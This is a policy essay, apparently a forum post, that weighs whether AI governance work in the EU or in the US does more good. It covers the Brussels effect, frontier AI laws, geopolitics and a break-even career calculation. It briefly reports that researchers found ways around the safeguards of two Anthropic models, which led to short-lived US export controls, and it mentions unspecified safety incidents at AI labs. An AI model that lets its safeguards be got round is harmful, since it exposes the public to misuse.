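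It's hard to show that the EU caused companies' safety practices, since several signatories' safety frameworks are older than the EU's Code of Practice. The EU's influence is easier to see when the Code requires something a company had recently stopped doing. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its safety framework, and a few months later it signed the Code, which requires developers to examine harmful manipulation. If OpenAI now tests for manipulation before releasing a model anywhere, the EU is the most likely reason. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the Code came out. The timing suggests the Code had some influence, but DeepMind had already researched manipulation for years.

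Companies have also delayed or withheld some AI releases in Europe. GovAI examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and found that 11% reached the EU later than the US or not at all. The figure for Britain was 7%. GovAI counted 68 delays and non-releases across both markets, and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the main cause, and GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any. But the data cover only ten months of the Act's duties on general-purpose models and end before the AI Office could enforce them.

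Releasing a product later in the EU is an easy way to treat markets differently, because the company doesn't have to build anything twice. It also gives the rest of the world none of the benefit of the EU's rules. The de facto effect requires developers to stay in the EU market, and the low rate of delays suggests that the Act hasn't driven them away, but it doesn't show that the Act changes how they behave elsewhere.

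*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* (2026), an opinion article in The Brussels Times, is more optimistic. It cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies, in which nearly half of those that mentioned the Act in their disclosures had headquarters outside the EU. This is weak evidence that the Act is changing AI outside Europe, because an American company that sells in Europe has to deal with the Act there and may mention it without changing anything at home.

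### What other governments have done

A foreign law that resembles the AI Act may not have been influenced by it, because governments facing the same technology can independently choose similar rules. Siegmann and Anderljung suggested checking who acted first and tracing specific routes of influence. They warned that timing can mislead, since a law can influence other countries while it's still a draft. Shared arbitrary details are also evidence of influence. Many governments might independently decide to regulate the largest models, but they are less likely to choose the same numerical threshold.

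Brazil is the clearest documented case of EU influence. The lawmaker who led work on an AI bill in its lower house said the EU's efforts were the main inspiration for proposed changes. The Senate passed a different, risk-based bill in December 2024. Chile's bill also sorts AI by risk, with categories much like the EU's. Schwab and colleagues describe both countries as still legislating in 2026.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, draws on both EU and US rules. Its category of "high-impact" AI resembles the EU's high-risk category. But its extra safety duties start at 10^26 training operations, the figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, rather than the EU's 10^25. The maximum fine is about $20,000, a negligible amount for a frontier developer.

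CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found few other countries imitating the EU's AI rules. The most notable was Peru, which has two AI laws that echo the EU's, though analysts doubted that it had the means to enforce them. Canada was drafting a similar framework, but its bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

The most important finding for longtermists comes from Schwab and colleagues, who mapped AI provisions in the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied, such as risk assessment and incident reporting, but only 22% of all provisions were in binding law. None of the 19 jurisdictions outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Countries have borrowed the EU's idea of sorting AI by risk much more readily than its rules for frontier models.

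Mok partly explains this in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* (2025). Many governments now want their own AI models, trained on local languages and cultures, and some see strict rules as an obstacle. This weakens the blueprint channel, which Siegmann and Anderljung expected to work best where no domestic AI industry would object.

The laws that matter most are American, because most frontier developers are there. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, closely resembles the Code in requiring large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. But a comparison by Gomez and others, cited by Schwab and colleagues, found that the two regimes differ even in the kinds of harm they cover. SB 53's terms "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents" have no direct counterparts in the EU regime.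 California also uses the threshold of 10^26. Its law descends from a bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, before work on the Code began. The most likely explanation for the resemblance is that both drew on the companies' own frameworks.

In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers that had signed the Code as complying with California's requirements. This resembles the lobbying that Siegmann and Anderljung predicted, except that OpenAI wanted to avoid a second set of rules rather than impose EU rules on its competitors. California didn't adopt the idea.

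New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, a month before the EU published the final Code. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law. So the best-documented case of borrowing between frontier AI regulators is one American state borrowing from another. Also that December, a bipartisan group of state lawmakers visited Paris and Brussels, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. The trip came too late to shape California's law but could influence later ones.

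The US federal government more likely arrived at a similar policy independently than borrowed it from the EU. *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026) reported in May that the Trump administration was moving towards mandatory evaluation of frontier models after opposing regulation for eighteen months. The administration had attacked European tech rules, so it is unlikely to have taken the idea from the EU. EU definitions in the federal text, or a provision that accepts evaluations done for the EU's AI Office, would be evidence of borrowing.

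## Whether EU work deserves priority over US work

If the most important AI laws are American, people who want to shape AI could work on those laws directly instead of hoping that European rules spread. The fourth premise therefore depends on whether EU work or US work would do more good.

### Where the developers are

Nicolas's first argument against the EU, in *Should you work in the European Union to do AGI governance?*, is that it isn't an AI superpower. The EU had only 10 of 74 known AGI projects, and those were far from the best funded. Disfold's list of 30 of the best-funded AI startups, from about the same time, had 16 American companies, nine Chinese, three British and none from the EU. Europe did better at publishing research, but that may be a poor guide to who will build AGI. A commenter under Torges's post pointed out that 28% of AI papers in 2017 came from Europe, but another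 replied that most of the papers they cared about came from the US or Britain.

European AI developers still raise far less money than American ones. *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario that opens with real events, recounts that the French developer Mistral raised €1.7 billion in 2025, mostly from the Dutch company ASML. OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round in March 2026, about 60 times as much. France, Germany and the Commission had planned to set up the world's best-funded nonprofit AI research organisation by the end of that month. They missed the deadline, partly because money was short and their advisers disagreed about what it should research.

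Nicolas expected the EU's influence to decline if it is proportional to the EU's share of the AI field. The Brussels effect is a reason to doubt that it is proportional, because the effect depends on customers, and Europe has many. But a company only has to consider European customers when it sells a model, so Nicolas's objection is much stronger for research inside a lab and for models that are never sold.

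### Military projects and fast decisions

The EU would matter even less if a military or intelligence agency developed AGI. Nicolas pointed out that the EU has no equivalent of the Pentagon, its research agency DARPA or the National Security Agency, and thought this would stay true for at least a decade. His best suggestion for how the EU could still have influence was that engineers might carry civilian quality standards into military labs, but he knew of no precedent for this. The AI Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

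Chiara, who works at Talos, which trains people for careers in European AI policy, raises a related problem in *Europe's current role in the global governance of AI*. The EU has strong central control over economic policy, but its member states control security and defence. If governments come to treat AI mainly as a security matter, EU institutions could lose influence to France and Germany as well as to the US.

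For example, the EU had no part in an early 2026 dispute over the permitted uses of a frontier model in war. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon ruled out using its Claude models for fully autonomous lethal weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens. According to *Europe 2031*, the Pentagon wanted to renegotiate those limits and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk when the company refused. Anthropic then won a preliminary injunction.

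Richard Ngo, an AI safety and governance researcher, made a broader version of this argument in a comment under Nicolas's post. He drew on two views of international relations: realism, which emphasises competition for power among states, and liberalism, which gives more weight to trade, law and institutions. Ngo thought the EU mattered mostly in a liberal world, and that the dynamics around catastrophic AGI would probably be closer to realism. Nicolas replied that realism roughly means low trust between actors from different countries. He agreed that low trust would weaken the Brussels effect and strengthen the military objection, but saw no other way it would make the EU less relevant.

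Ngo also expected that governing AGI would require quick and decisive action. He could imagine the US government managing this through new agencies or presidential powers, but found it much harder to imagine the EU doing so. Nicolas agreed this was a serious point. The EU has to persuade 27 governments, its budget is about 1.5% of GDP compared with about 20% for the US federal government, and it has nothing like an executive order.

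But Nicolas thought speed mattered mainly if governments had only three to six months to act. Over a longer period, they would need legislation, and he thought Congress had been deadlocked for 12 years while the EU had passed technology laws relatively easily. He hoped that by the time governments had to respond quickly, a regulator would already have years of experience inspecting AI systems.

The US imposed and lifted export controls on two of Anthropic's frontier models, Mythos and Fable, within a month, which supports Ngo's point about speed. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department imposed the controls in June, after researchers found ways around the models' safeguards. The department lifted them on 30 June after a national security review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).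 The EU's AI Office, by contrast, was still preparing to open formal investigations in December over incidents that companies had disclosed in the summer.

Fast decisions are also easy to reverse. On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, including its reporting duties for developers of the largest models. People who had spent a year on that order lost much of their work. The EU has weakened parts of the AI Act, but this took months of negotiation, and the duties for developers of frontier models survived.

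### Slowing American companies more than Chinese ones

Nicolas worries that EU rules would slow American research more than Chinese research, because American AI companies earn more in the EU and so have more reason to comply. If compliance slows research, a Chinese developer becomes more likely to build AGI first.

The argument holds only if the rules slow capabilities research and the American lead is small enough for the delay to matter. Alignment, meaning getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, must also be fairly easy, because otherwise whoever builds AGI first might not be able to control it. Finally, Chinese developers must be less likely than American ones to use a controllable AGI well.

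The assumption that EU rules significantly slow research is doubtful. Most of the Code's safety duties resemble promises the leading companies had already made, and the delays GovAI found were in releasing products in Europe. The assumption about alignment also looks weak, given the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. If alignment is hard, slowing the leader could even be good, unless it lets a less careful rival catch up.

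Europe has probably slowed AI development in China more than the AI Act has slowed it in the US. ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on cutting-edge chips, and the Dutch government has never let it ship those machines to China. A shortage of computing power is one of the main limits on Chinese AI developers.

ASML gives the EU less power than it seems to, although people often cite it as a reason to work on the EU, and Ngo named it as a possible source of European influence. The Dutch government decides on export licences, and it tightened them under heavy American pressure. Nicolas doubted that the EU could ever use the chip supply chain strategically, given its internal divisions and its commitment to open trade. Someone who wants to influence what ASML sells should probably work in The Hague or Washington.

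### European developers and diplomacy

*Reasons why EU laws/policies might be important for AI outcomes* gives three scenarios in which the EU's own developers would matter. A European company might lead. It might be close enough behind to change how the leaders behave. Or there might be three to ten important developers, some of them European, perhaps because progress is gradual or because the main danger is misuse rather than accidents. Aird noted that longtermists tend to think a European leader very unlikely, but he wasn't sure he had seen anyone carefully analyse that view or consider the other two scenarios.

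Mistral's finances make the first scenario look remote, and the second isn't much more likely, since OpenAI has little reason to speed up in response to a company with so much less money. The third is more plausible. A model can help someone carry out a cyberattack without being the best in the world, and the AI Office has more power over a company based in Paris than over one that can leave the European market. Ngo added that AGI development is hard to predict and that a few unusual founders could create a European DeepMind.

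Chiara argues that Europe needs "sovereign AI capacity", including its own infrastructure and expertise, to act as a stabilising third pole between the US and China. Torges wrote that a European build-up might worsen the race between the US and China, or might slow it by adding a more safety-conscious participant, and he didn't know which. A longtermist should want an answer to that question before devoting a career to building European capacity.

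The diplomatic case for prioritizing EU work is that Europe can bring other countries together. Nicolas noted that the EU had better relations with China than the US did, and that it helped lead several international AI partnerships. One of these was the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, which held its last ministerial meeting of the Biden years in April 2024. The second Trump administration has since attacked European technology rules, which leaves less room for joint standards.

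*AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, recommends a different partnership, in which the EU works with "middle powers" such as Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore to build an alternative to the American and Chinese models. This alternative would combine moderate state control with a more competitive AI industry. It might suit Europe's economy, but it isn't designed to reduce existential risk. CERRE itself notes that regulators find it harder to monitor many companies than a few.

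Mediation is an even weaker reason to choose Brussels. Torges thought other countries could help mediate if the US and China negotiated over AI, but his main examples were Switzerland and Norway, which aren't in the EU. He also thought that France, Germany and Britain had much more influence in most international bodies than the EU did. A European who wants to work on an AI treaty may do better in a national foreign ministry.

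### American law in late 2026

The strongest point in the EU's favour is that it has a binding law on frontier models and the US federal government doesn't. Mills reports that an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for assessing the security of frontier models and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release.

Some American states have gone further. Illinois has joined California and New York in passing a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But Congress could override all three laws. In June a Republican and a Democrat in the House drafted a bill that would have blocked state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a later Senate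 draft would also override state laws, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models.

Federal agencies can also act without a new law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed both companies. The FTC can pursue unfair or deceptive practices, which might include breaking a published safety promise. But it has no general power to make a company test its models for dangerous capabilities, which the AI Act requires.

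Federal inaction may not last. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and plan bills to require independent testing of advanced AI and to clarify when companies are liable for harm, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Trump has repeatedly rejected mandatory rules, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats could instead attach AI provisions to bills that Congress must pass every year.

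Whether this favours Brussels depends on when the important decisions are made. In 2022 Nicolas argued that people should work on the EU because it was writing its rules at that time. By the same reasoning, 2027 could be a good time to be in Washington, where the legislation is not yet settled and might include a power to block models. But if Trump vetoes every AI bill until he leaves office in January 2029, and transformative AI arrives before then, improving how the EU enforces its existing law could be worth more than drafting a better US law.

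### Citizenship, crowding and career capital

Torges wrote in 2019 that the best case for working on European governance probably rests on personal fit and comparative advantage (being better placed for one kind of work than for another, relative to the other people who could do it). The more general reasons seemed fairly weak to him, and he never claimed that Europe mattered more than the US.

Much of the answer depends on a person's citizenship. Many US government jobs are closed to foreigners, and *More EAs should consider working for the EU* says that careers in the EU institutions are generally open only to EU citizens. A Polish lawyer and an American lawyer with the same skills therefore have very different options, even if they agree about which government matters more. Think tanks and companies are more flexible, but applicants may still need a visa.

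Jobs at the EU institutions are hard to get, even for eligible applicants. In 2019 the EU's main entry-level competition for permanent officials had about 25,000 applicants for 147 places on its reserve list, from which the institutions recruit. The 2026 competition offered 1,490 places. If the same number of people applied, about 6% would get on the list, and the Commission staff who wrote the post guessed that around a third of those would be hired. About 2% of applicants would then get a job, or fewer if, as the staff expected, substantially more people applied. The other common route is a five-month traineeship, after which perhaps 10–20% of trainees stay on.

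Torges offered diminishing returns as another reason. If many capable people already work on American policy, one more person adds less there than in Brussels. A commenter replied that this is true of almost any popular field. The argument favours Europe only if returns in the US and China fall very rapidly, which the commenter doubted, or if work in Europe is already worth a fair amount, which the commenter found plausible but thought Torges still had to show.

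It's hard to say how crowded the European field has become. Nicolas's figure of about five full-time workers in January 2022 includes people at nonprofits but covers only AI. The Commission staff's guess for 2026, roughly two dozen effective altruists or people close to the movement, covers all causes, but only within the EU institutions, so comparing the two doesn't give a meaningful growth rate. Still, Talos alone trains more than 40 fellows a year, so Nicolas's figure is surely out of date.

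The Commission staff also argued that often none of an official's impact would have happened without them, because the person hired in their place would have had very different values. This argument is more convincing for a unit that handles development aid than for the AI Office's safety team, which probably attracts applicants who already worry about advanced AI. A new hire's contribution to that team is closer to the difference between what they achieve and what the next-best safety researcher would have achieved.

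Nicolas thought EU jobs were also good for career capital, the skills and contacts that help in later jobs, because they're hard to get and well connected. He mentioned government affairs at a top AI company as a possible next step. Someone who has spent three years judging frontier safety tests would be useful to almost any government or lab, but knowing how to get an amendment through the Council is much less useful in Washington, and a European who still can't work for the US government can't use that knowledge there at all.

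### A break-even example

Suppose, for illustration, that US policy matters five times as much as EU policy. Someone would then need more than five times as much influence on EU policy as on US policy for EU work to deserve priority.

Suppose a policy job in Brussels does 1 unit of good and a similar job in Washington does 5. A person can compare them by multiplying each amount by their chance of getting the job. A 4% chance in Washington has an expected value of 0.04 × 5 = 0.2 units. The Brussels job matches that if the chance of getting it is 20%, which is five times as high.

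| Assumption | Good done in Washington | Good done in Brussels | How many times likelier the Brussels job must be | Chance needed in Brussels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| US policy matters ten times as much | 10 | 1 | 10 | 40% |
| US policy matters twice as much | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8% |
| Crowding halves what one more person adds in Washington | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 10% |
| Either job also builds career capital worth 1 unit | 6 | 2 | 3 | 12% |

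A European with good contacts in Brussels and no right to work in the US could easily pass the test in most of these rows, but an American usually couldn't. In the starting case, Washington is the better choice for anyone with more than a 20% chance of getting a job there, because even a guaranteed job in Brussels would be worth less than that chance.

Career capital strengthens the case for Brussels in the last row only because both jobs get the same amount. If contacts made in Washington are also worth five times as much as those made in Brussels, the required advantage rises back to five.

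The figure of five is the hardest input to estimate, and Aird's unpublished project idea is the only item on his list that set out to study something like it. People who expect a government-run AGI project should use a much higher number, since the EU would have almost no say in it. Those who expect companies to keep selling their best models in Europe while Congress stays deadlocked could reasonably use two or less. Europeans may also have a better option than working in Brussels or Washington. Those who could work at a frontier lab or for the British government should do the same calculation for those jobs, and choose Brussels only if it comes out ahead of the best alternative.
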